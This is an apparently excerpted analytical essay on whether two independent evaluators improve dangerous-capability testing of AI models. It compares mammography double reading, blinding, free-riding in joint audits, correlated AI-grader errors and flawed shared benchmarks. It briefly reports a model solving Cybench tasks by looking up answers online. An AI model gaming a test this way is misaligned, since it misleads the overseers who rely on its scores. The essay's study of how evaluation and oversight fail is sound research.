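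Real data include only two particular readers' judgements of each image, so for the 2024 study Gommers and colleagues built a model to estimate how every reader would have judged every image. They used it to simulate 1.46 million examinations under each of seven pairing rules. Again, no rule led to significantly more cancers being found than random pairing. Pairing readers with similar detection rates was clearly worse. In England, such pairs found 81.2 per cent of cancers, while random pairs found 85.4 per cent.

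Pairing strong readers with weak ones can reduce the average share of cancers missed. Suppose that half of the readers miss 10 per cent of cancers and half miss 50 per cent, and that their misses are independent. If readers are paired with others of the same ability, the strong pairs miss 1 per cent and the weak pairs 25 per cent, for an average of 13 per cent. If each strong reader has a weak partner, every pair misses 5 per cent. A regulator with a few excellent evaluators and several mediocre ones would likewise do better to spread the excellent ones across the models it most wants tested.

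Pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates reduced false alarms by 3 to 5 per cent without a significant loss of detection.

Neither study shows whether it helps to pair readers who find different things difficult. The 2023 study sorted readers by how much they found rather than what they found. The 2024 model assigns each reader a general tendency to flag images and each image a level of difficulty that is the same for every reader. It is close to Eckhardt and Lee's model, and it cannot represent difficulty that differs between readers, as Littlewood and Miller's model would. Gommers and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the best pairs might combine a reader who is good at spotting calcifications with one who is better at soft-tissue lesions, but their studies did not test this.

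The CO-OPS trial tried another way to make the two readers differ. English readers work through mammograms in batches, and many psychologists believed that people miss more as they tire. If so, two readers who go through a batch in the same order would tire at the same point and miss cancers in the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, report a randomised trial of 1.2 million women at 46 centres in which one group's second readers worked through the batch in reverse. This made no difference to the number of cancers detected.

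A later analysis by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, explains the result. It found that detection did not decline even after a reader had examined 200 women's mammograms without a proper break. Readers became faster, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66 per cent at the start of a session to 3.24 per cent at the 200th woman, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Reversing the order to separate the readers' tired spells could not reduce misses, because tiredness was not causing them. A rule meant to make AI evaluators more independent could fail in the same way if it targets something that plausibly causes shared misses but does not.

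### Pairing a radiologist with AI

Image-reading AI is a more promising source of different errors because it learns to recognise cancer differently from a radiologist. In the ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. Dembrower (2023) describes the design as fully blinded, which let the researchers compare any combination of the three.

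Screening found 269 cancers that had been flagged by at least one of the two radiologists or the AI. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the two radiologists together flagged 250 of them, while the first radiologist and the AI flagged 261, or 11 more. So the AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had, and the second radiologist flagged eight that the first radiologist and the AI had not.

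Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) attributes the gain to AI and humans perceiving images slightly differently. That may well be right, but an AI that tended to miss the same cancers as the radiologist, and missed fewer overall, could also explain the 11 extra cancers found. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need each reader's miss rate and the number of cancers that all three missed. By definition, the 269 cancers exclude any that all three missed, so they cannot be used to calculate a ρ to compare with the Dutch one.

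When two readers are paired, the effect of one reader's skill is easily mistaken for the effect of the differences between them. In the Danish study *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced than the first readers and performed better on every measure. The researchers therefore expected the same AI system to detect fewer cancers when it replaced the second reader than when it replaced the first.

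A second reader who disagrees more often also creates more work for the arbiters. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of the two human readers with AI in 275,900 cases. Cancer detection was at least as good as with two humans, but the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.3 to 12.3 per cent. The total human workload still fell by at least 30 per cent, because the AI did half of the initial readings.

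The largest randomised trial, MASAI, used AI differently, to determine whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and to help them detect suspicious areas. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the double-reading group, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. Most women in that group must therefore have had only one human reader.

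*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which cover the cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. AI-supported screening was therefore not meaningfully worse by the trial's standard, but the lower rate of these cancers could easily be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of known cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other, a significant difference. Overdiagnosis can inflate this measure, because harmless cancers count as successes if screening finds them but are never counted if it misses them. However, the improvement was in invasive rather than in situ cancers, so overdiagnosis is less likely to explain all of it.

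Other trials leave more doubt about the size of the benefit. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised or paired trials, including MASAI, and estimated that AI raised detection by 13 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 17 per cent fall to a 55 per cent rise.

MASAI provides even less evidence than ScreenTrustCAD about whether AI and radiologists make different errors. The radiologists read with the AI's help, so the trial did not record two separate judgements. The gain could have come from the AI detecting what radiologists overlook, from the AI choosing which women needed two readers, or from radiologists looking harder at the areas it marked. The AI's errors can also mislead radiologists, and Sánchez reports smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was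 wrong.

MASAI mainly challenges the case for a two-evaluator rule. One radiologist with a good tool, joined by a colleague on selected cases, did at least as well as two radiologists reading every case. A regulator should therefore compare adding a second evaluator with giving the first one better tools or a larger budget for the same methods.

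## When the second examiner follows the first

Two examiners sometimes agree because one has followed the other. In many breast-screening programmes, the second reader can see the first reader's decision before making their own. Suppose the first reader recalls a woman because of a faint shadow that the second reader, working alone, would have judged harmless. The second reader sees the recall, looks again, finds the shadow suspicious and recalls her too. Arbiters usually look only at disagreements, so no third reader examines the images. The records show two specialists agreeing, with no sign that one followed the other.

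Copying a pass is more dangerous. If the second reader drops a doubt because the first saw nothing, the woman goes home, possibly with cancer. Evaluator B could make the same mistake with the server in the earlier example. After reading that A's twenty attempts failed, B might make a few more and report "below threshold" without trying the debugging tool that would have let the model in. The developer would then have two matching reports and no disagreement to investigate.

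Blinding removes this kind of influence by hiding A's result until B has recorded their own. Three studies of mammography suggest how much difference blinding makes.

### The English comparison

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres that took part in the CO-OPS trial. The centres' software can replace the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", and second readers were blinded this way for about a third of the women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases with blinding and 33.0 per cent without it. If the first reader's influence explains the whole gap, about 2,200 disagreements went unrecorded.

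Second readers did not seem to copy the first reader's passes. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had passed, second readers recalled an estimated 2.33 per cent when blinded to the first reader's decision and 2.32 per cent when not. This may be because a recall draws attention to something on the image, while the second reader learns very little from a pass, since first readers pass about 95 per cent of women.

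With blinding, 22.1 per cent of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent without it. Blinding did not clearly change the number of cancers found. When cancers that appeared within three years are included, the centres caught 82.4 per cent of cancers with blinding and 82.6 per cent without. In England, influence seems to have led to extra false alarms rather than extra misses.

Cooper and colleagues admit that something other than blinding may explain part of this. Most centres blinded their second readers either nearly always or hardly ever, so the study largely compares different centres. First readers have no earlier decision to copy, but they too recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09 against 5.35 per cent). Those centres may have had more experienced readers or different patients, or first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague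 will see their decision. Still, a general difference between centres would not easily explain why second readers' behaviour changed only when the first reader had recalled the woman. The link between blinding and fewer recalls also held within the six centres that used both methods.

### Why the Dutch result differs

In the only earlier direct comparison that Cooper and colleagues identified, from the south of the Netherlands, blinding did reduce missed cancers. The programme found 83 per cent of known cancers with blinding and 76 per cent without. It alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading over 87,487 screenings, so differences between centres are a less likely explanation for the result. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 4.4 more recalls.

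The two countries treat disagreements differently. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, so a second reader who agreed with a recall did not change the outcome. Under this rule, unblinded reading could find fewer cancers only if readers cleared women they would otherwise have recalled. Most likely, some second readers dropped their doubts after seeing that the first reader had cleared the woman.

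The number of women flagged by only one reader supports the same conclusion. With blinding, 830 of 1,452 recalls came from a single reader, but without it only 346 of 1,188 did. Recalls by both readers rose from 622 to 842, so some second readers had evidently followed the first reader's recall. But total recalls fell by 264, which suggests that others had accepted a pass they would otherwise have contradicted. It is unclear why Dutch readers would follow passes when English readers did not. English readers may have been more willing to contradict a colleague's pass because they knew an arbiter would check, whereas a Dutch reader who did so sent the woman for tests on their own authority.

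Arbitration also reduces the benefit of blinding. In a retrospective review, a third Dutch radiologist's rulings on the disagreements would have lowered the share of cancers found from 83 to 76 per cent with blinding and from 76 to 73 per cent without it. The advantage of blinding shrank from about seven percentage points to three because the arbiter dismissed many of the cancers that only one reader had flagged. The arbiter might have decided differently with real patients. But a regulator that blinds two evaluators and then lets a third overrule a success that only one of them achieved would risk losing much of the benefit of blinding.

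### Deferring to experience

In Scotland, second readers start out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 cases there, read by 11 people with one to 20 years' experience. Second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than they were. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's lead in experience was −0.40. For four of the ten readers compared in both roles, agreement with the same partners also depended on who read first. If neither reader influenced the other, the order should make little difference.

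Yet pairs who agreed more did not find fewer cancers or recall more women. Deference may be harmless or even sensible, since a novice who gives way to a better reader will often be right. It also saves work, as a pair with an agreement score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement, sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a score of 0.4. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could learn by starting as unblinded second readers.

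The less favourable reading is that the study was too small to detect the harm. Its 712 cancers were spread over 81 pairs of readers, about nine per pair, so a pair's count could easily be a third too high or too low by chance. The researchers also had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, which are the best evidence of misses, and no record of which second readers had looked at the first opinion. The result is good evidence that readers defer, but weak evidence that deferring is safe. A second reader who always copied a skilled first reader would do no visible harm, but would find no extra cancers.

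An outside evaluator who reads the developer's results before testing is in a similar position to the novice, because the developer knows the model better and has had longer to test it. No comparable study has measured how much AI evaluators defer to developers. They do not always defer, even when most of their information comes from the developer, as METR did not when it disagreed with Anthropic over its February risk report.

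### Agreement that blinding cannot prevent

Even examiners who never see each other's results can miss the same things. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) looked only at English cases in which the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. Among women who had attended screening before, 5,577 had a cancer found at the screening studied, before the next one, or at the next one. Both readers had passed 2,464 of these women. If their misses had been independent, the number would have been about 1,344. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because many of the cancers found at the next screening, about three years later, would not have been visible earlier. Copying can hardly explain the excess, but the readers did share the same images and similar training.

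AI evaluators can share much more than that, starting with their software. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released a testing toolkit called Inspect in 2024. In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a METR engineer calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. A companion library has more than 200 ready-made tests. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal for the library, the library's users include UK AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and CAISI, the US government's testing body.

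Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the company gave up its own framework. Building the same tools separately wasted effort, and moving tests into a partner's software was "quite painful". Apollo hoped the whole community would converge on Inspect as the standard for sharing tests. It listed drawbacks, including less control and a longer wait for new features, but did not mention the chance that everyone would make the same mistakes.

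That risk is fairly small if evaluators share only the software that runs tests and keeps logs. Many users will find its bugs, and each evaluator can still write their own tasks and scaffold. Shared tasks and default settings are more worrying because they determine which capabilities a test can detect.

Programming benchmarks show how common faulty tasks can be. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 27.6 per cent of that benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a similar finding about SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had previously endorsed. Two evaluators who both used one of these benchmarks would record many of the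 same false failures, even if a regulator kept them strictly apart.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have similar faults. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two public cyberattack benchmarks on two models. All three began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The models ran into bugs in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the bugs may have lowered their scores. A second evaluator using the same machines would have repeated the error. One model also scored worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes outputs more random, while the other's scores hardly changed. A shared default setting can therefore understate one model's abilities but not another's.

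The exercise was meant to study testing methods, and the three bodies learned about these effects partly by varying the settings. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference for these two models. But in other tests, UK AISI found that about 8 per cent of its tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. Two evaluators who both stopped at 10 million would have missed those successes.

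Two institutes can also publish a joint assessment that rests largely on one test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates the Chinese model's overall cyberattack ability from a single public benchmark of 41 tasks, though the institutes also ran a simulated attack on a company network. They gave the estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models because it came from one benchmark. Having a second institute run the same 41 tasks would not correct a flaw in them.

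Evaluators who use the same benchmark can also raise the same false alarm. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the joint exercise, by finding the answers online. Another evaluator who gave the model internet access could easily have counted the same invalid successes. Evaluators can guard against this by writing new tasks. CAISI did so when it assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which scored significantly below Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark that CAISI had created.

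### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Two evaluators may also choose the same language model to grade open-ended answers. *Veritas* (2026) includes an audit of 500 tasks from a benchmark with a single shared AI grader. The grader changed its verdict on 72 of the tasks when given identical input again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that had merely been reworded. A second evaluator might catch the first kind of error by running the grader again, but the second kind is more likely to recur.

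The joint exercise also tested how well two AI graders could judge whether agents had leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. The graders disagreed with human markers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and they were too lenient in most languages. Two lenient graders could agree that an agent had behaved safely when a human marker would have noticed that it had not.

Using graders from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 examples, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),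 where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. The most closely correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

If two evaluators each missed 30 per cent of capabilities, and their misses were as closely correlated as those graders' errors, they would both miss about 17 per cent, rather than the 9 per cent expected if their misses were independent. This is only an illustration, because grading is one of several sources of misses and judging sentences is very different from judging a cyberattack. But Kohli found similar correlations when the models had to choose the better of two answers, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation.

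A different kind of grader may not solve the problem either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They took 84 of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, and checked how three language models had marked the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 48 per cent.

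Rao and Callison-Burch could not determine the cause, which matters for choosing a remedy. The models may have learned the same habits in training, or the rubrics they all read may have left out conventions that the human markers followed. If the rubrics caused the errors, two evaluators could avoid some shared errors by each writing their own, even if they use the same grader.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. This overlap tended to be greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

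Kim and colleagues also found that a grader marks down models more accurate than itself, because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. Dangerous capability assessments often test a new model that may be more capable than any grader available to the evaluators, so both evaluators could underestimate it for the same reason. Expert rubrics should reduce this problem because the grader no longer has to know the answer. Checking a sample of the grader's scores against human scores should also help.

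### The case for and against blinding

Blinding the second examiner to the first's finding takes little effort and keeps disagreements visible. The Dutch results suggest that it reduces misses most when a positive finding from either examiner is enough, which is also the best starting rule for dangerous capabilities. False alarms rose with blinding in the Dutch results but fell at the English centres, which use arbitration. False alarms matter less in testing AI models than in screening women, because a reviewer can check the logs of a reported success, whereas a woman has to go through further tests.

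A stronger objection is that blinding wastes time. If evaluator B has ten business days, it may spend half of them repeating what evaluator A has already tried. If B knew that A had given the model no debugging tool, B could start by providing one. But B might also reuse A's scaffold and prompts to save time, and so miss whatever else A had overlooked.

Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by working in two stages. B first tests the model with its own methods and records a result, then reads A's records and spends the remaining time on approaches that neither has tried. The time when B sees A's result should be fixed in advance. Scottish readers could look at their partners' results whenever they liked. Those with the least experience relative to their partners had the most reason to look, and they also agreed with their partners most.

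## Why two examiners may each do less work

Blinding does not prevent free-riding, because both examiners still know that someone else is examining the same thing. One may decide not to build a debugging tool, thinking the other has probably built one, and the other may reason the same way.

### The theory of free-riding in joint audits

In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modeled this worry mathematically, in what they describe as the first theoretical study of joint audits. They measure audit quality by how precisely the evidence establishes the true figures. In the model, each auditor pays for its own work but also benefits from its partner's.

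The model assumes that a big audit firm can produce extra precision more cheaply than a small one. It also assumes that the big firm bears a larger proportion of the loss if the accounts turn out to be wrong, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

Two big firms then produce the same precision as one big firm alone, and charge lower fees. The saving assumes that coordination costs nothing, and Deng and colleagues note that a fixed cost of working together could exceed it. A big firm paired with a small one produces less precision than the big firm would alone. Fees also fall in this case if the small firm is nearly as efficient and the big firm bears most of the loss. The lower precision counts against the European Commission's 2010 preference for pairing big firms with smaller ones to open up the audit market.

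### A worked example

A simplified illustration, which is not Deng and colleagues' own model, gives the same pattern. Suppose examiner i puts in effort hᵢ at a cost of cᵢ·hᵢ²/2. Squaring the effort makes each extra hour more expensive than the last, as when a team has to work overtime. Total effort is H = h₁ + h₂, and the expected loss from missed problems is L/H, so doubling the total effort halves the loss. Examiner i bears a share sᵢ of that loss and chooses the effort that minimises its own total cost, taking the other's effort as given:

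cᵢ·hᵢ²/2 + sᵢ·L/H

The minimum comes where a little more effort would cost as much as it saves, which is where cᵢ·hᵢ = sᵢ·L/H². Dividing by cᵢ and adding the two examiners' equations gives H on the left-hand side, and multiplying by H² then gives:

H³ = L(s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂)

The table sets L at 1, and c at 1 for an ordinary examiner.

| Arrangement | First examiner's effort | Second examiner's effort | Total |
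|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner bears the whole loss | 1 | none | 1 |
| Two equal examiners split the loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The second has doubled costs and 30% of the loss | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Two equal examiners each bear the whole loss | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

Two equal examiners who split the loss each do half the work, so the pair is no more thorough than one. Their combined cost of effort is 0.25 instead of 0.5, because neither works the last, most expensive hours. With a less efficient partner, total effort drops, because 30 per cent of the loss now falls on someone for whom preventing it is more expensive. Both results match those of Deng and colleagues, as does the pattern of fees, if fees cover effort and expected losses. Fees fall from 1.5 to 1.39 in the third row, and would rise above 1.5 only if the partner were far less efficient and bore a large part of the loss.

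The second examiner adds something only in the last row, where its stake is added to the first examiner's instead of taken from it. Even there, each examiner puts in 37 per cent less effort than it would alone.

That gain depends on each extra hour of effort being more burdensome than the last. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, assumed that every hour is equally burdensome, and found that two identical people who each bear the whole loss do no more in total than one. Once one has worked until another hour isn't worthwhile, it isn't worthwhile for the other either. If the two split the loss, a constant burden per hour would cut total effort in the illustration to 0.71. A rising burden seems realistic for an evaluator with a small staff and ten business days. It is less realistic for work that consists mainly of buying computing time, since the hundredth attempt at a task costs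 about as much as the first.

Joint liability could resemble either the second row or the fourth, depending on whether each examiner may have to pay for everything or only for its part. In a laboratory experiment, *Compliance in Teams* found that pairs followed rules substantially less often than individuals did. It attributed this to shared liability, because deciding together made no difference. But the experiment tested whether people follow a rule, which is different from searching hard for a problem. By contrast, according to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, the Vivendi scandal of the early 2000s showed that joint liability gives auditors a strong incentive to expose irregularities. Arthur Andersen kept quiet about how Vivendi had accounted for an acquisition, while its smaller partner, Salustro Reydel, disclosed the problem.

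### What experiments have found about effort

Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues called for laboratory experiments on whether joint auditors free-ride. Psychologists have run such experiments on other kinds of work and call the effect social loafing.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people had to check an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks, and each found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. As a result, these pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better.

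A 25 per cent drop in each person's detection rate would not normally cancel the whole benefit of adding a second person. If someone working alone found 70 per cent of failures, each partner would find 52.5 per cent, and the pair would find 77 per cent if their misses were independent. The partners in the experiment may therefore have often missed the same failures, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

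People who work one after the other seem to loaf less, as long as the second cannot see what the first found. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets in a task modelled on mammography. Neither partner showed any sign of loafing when the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent significantly less time searching, but they still found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs outperformed people working alone in both experiments.

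The partner's reputation matters too. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked documents that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not when the reviewer had been unreliable. An outside evaluator may therefore be more tempted to relax when following a well-regarded developer than when following a careless one.

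These experiments suggest that an examiner's effort should be visible to whoever judges the work, but showing it to the partner may reduce that effort. In Varian's model, if the second person can see how much the first has done before deciding how much to do, the first may do nothing and leave the work to the second. This arrangement is never more reliable than having both choose at the same time, and is sometimes less reliable.

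### Double-checking medication

Hospitals have tried a two-examiner rule on a large scale by requiring two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these. Nurses almost always complied, but only 36 doses, or 1 per cent, received an independent check. In 92.5 per cent of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer the second was supposed to work out.

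Mandatory double-checks were not significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Only 231 of the mandatory cases lacked a complete double-check, so the comparison group was small and a useful benefit remains possible. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower, a significant difference. People may check more carefully when they see a reason to, but the nurses who volunteered may also have been more careful to begin with.

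An older study, which *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* calls a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. This is also a 29 per cent reduction, though the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. Double-checking also takes a lot of time. In the children's hospital, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

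Nurses sometimes omit required double-checks altogether. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, report that nurses carried out between about half and nearly all of the required checks, depending on the study. Some skipped a check because they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy, which looks like free-riding. Others were short of time or could not find a second nurse, and junior nurses sometimes hesitated to question a senior colleague. Feedback on individual performance would do little to help a nurse who can't find a second checker. A regulator could likewise assume that an evaluator was free-riding when it had too much work.

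### How much loafing would cancel the benefit

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can make a system less safe. The paper responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks. One of Sagan's reasons was "social shirking", in which each guard relies on the others.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, set out the numbers behind this argument. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that every additional guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards, none is effective. Bunn pointed out that this collapse happens because Sagan subtracted a fixed amount for each added guard. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the effectiveness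 of the force as a whole never collapses. Bunn thought this more plausible, given how many facilities use large guard forces, but noted that no public data showed how strong the effect was.

The two-guard case matters more for a two-evaluator rule than the argument about six guards. Under Sagan's assumptions, two guards are each 60 per cent effective, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a single guard. Under Bunn's assumptions, the chance with two guards is 87 per cent. Both calculations treat the guards' failures as independent, but evaluators' misses may not be.

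The both-miss formula shows how loafing and correlated misses combine. Suppose an evaluator working alone misses 30 per cent of capabilities. If the two evaluators' misses are independent, loafing would have to raise each one's miss rate to 55 per cent before the pair did no better than one evaluator working alone. If the correlation is 0.5, a rise to 42 per cent is enough. Loafing is therefore most damaging when the evaluators use similar methods and the second already has little to add.

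A partner can also make people work harder. Bunn cites guards at American nuclear plants who said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, but who might fight if they had more colleagues with them. Cymek notes that people sometimes try to outdo each other when others can see what each person did.

### Competing to please the client

An examiner may also hold back because it could lose the client by searching thoroughly. Opinion shopping means looking for an examiner likely to give a favourable verdict. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues credit a 2012 draft by Deng and colleagues with the argument that joint audits encourage this practice by making the auditors compete to please the client.

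Studies of ordinary audits show that the incentive is real. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 financially distressed companies between 2004 and 2012. The research suggested that such companies could find a new auditor less likely to raise concerns, and linked the practice to worse audits. The Trusted Professional's *More Competition Between Audit Firms Means More Opinion Shopping by Clients* describes another study, which found that opinion shopping rose with competition and was more likely to succeed when the company dismissed its auditor late in the reporting period. *Contagious Deregulation* found that auditors who had lost clients because of a reform issued fewer negative audits to their remaining clients, apparently to avoid losing more.

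How much a developer could gain by shopping for lenient evaluators depends on the rule for disagreements. The developer needs only one lenient evaluator if both must agree before a capability counts, but two if either one's finding is enough. A developer that chooses both evaluators might find two lenient ones. Each could then please the developer without dismissing any evidence, by not trying very hard to elicit the capability.

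### How well the theory fits AI evaluators

Audit firms work for fees and can face lawsuits. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits or government bodies and generally have little legal liability for missing a capability. The theory can still apply to them, but their motive to avoid misses comes mostly from their reputation and mission.

An evaluator that cares mainly about preventing harm treats the whole loss as its own, as in the last row of the table. Two such evaluators do more in total than one, but each does less than it would alone, because its partner's work makes its own less necessary. This may be sensible, because if METR spends less time on an AI model that another organisation is testing thoroughly, it can use that time on an AI model or a risk that nobody else is examining. The theoretical model leaves out this benefit because it counts only the work done on one assessment.

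Evaluators in a joint evaluation sign one report and share the embarrassment if it turns out to be wrong. In a double evaluation, each publishes its own report, so if A finds a capability that B missed, only B is embarrassed. This risk to its reputation gives B a reason to work hard that the illustration omits. The reason is weak when B expects A to miss the capability too, because a capability that both miss may never be discovered.

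Deng and colleagues' pairing of a big firm with a small one most closely resembles a developer working with a small outside evaluator. The developer can usually test its own model more cheaply, and has more to lose if the model causes harm. Suppose the outsider's costs are twice the developer's. If a reassuring outside report lets the developer shift 30 per cent of the blame to the outsider, total effort falls to 0.95, as in the third row. If the developer keeps full responsibility and the outsider takes on an additional stake of the same size, total effort rises to 1.05. The gain is small because the outsider's effort is expensive and the developer slightly reduces its own effort in response.

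## What joint audits have done to audit quality and cost

For decades, Denmark and France both required large companies to hire two audit firms, so researchers can compare the predictions about free-riding with what happened. Most studies have found higher fees and no clear difference in quality. But researchers can rarely tell how good an audit was, so when they find no difference, the second auditor may have added nothing or the study may have failed to detect an improvement.

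### How researchers measure audit quality

A good audit finds the serious errors in a company's accounts and gets the company to correct or disclose them. Nobody can count the errors that audits miss, because many are never discovered. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of audit quality, mainly in the published accounts.

The most common sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Managers have some discretion over these entries and can use it to make profits look better. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals would normally be, and treat any difference as a sign of manipulation that the auditor allowed. Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality*, use this formula:

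abnormal accruals = WCₜ − (WCₜ₋₁ / Sₜ₋₁) × Sₜ

Here WC is working capital without cash (roughly, stock and unpaid customer bills minus unpaid supplier bills), S is sales and t is the year. Suppose a company had working capital of €20 million on sales of €100 million, and a year later had €27 million on sales of €110 million. The formula predicts €22 million, so €5 million counts as abnormal. The abnormal amount would be the same whether the managers had invented €5 million of sales or the company had stocked up before launching a product. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues acknowledge that such models have limited power to detect manipulation.

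A second measure is how often auditors issue going-concern warnings, that is, warn that a company may not be able to stay in business. Managers dislike these warnings, so issuing one suggests that an auditor is independent. Unlike accruals, a warning is the auditor's own decision. But warnings are too rare in small countries to allow useful comparisons, and a higher rate is not always better, because an auditor who warned about every client would get a perfect score.

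Researchers also count companies whose profits only just beat the previous year's. Investors usually expect profits to rise, so managers who are about to fall slightly short have a reason to adjust the accounts. If many companies report very small increases, auditors may be allowing such adjustments, although some of those increases are real.

All three measures depend on the company as well as the auditor, and none shows what one auditor caught that the other had missed. Auditing has no equivalent of the count that screening programmes can make of cancers flagged only by the second reader, so nobody can calculate a ρ for a pair of auditors.

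### Why Denmark dropped the rule

From 1930 to 2004, Danish law required listed companies to have two auditors but did not specify how they should share the work. One firm often billed more than 80 per cent of the fee. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, cites a study of 2002 data in which one firm did at least 80 per cent of the audit at half the companies.

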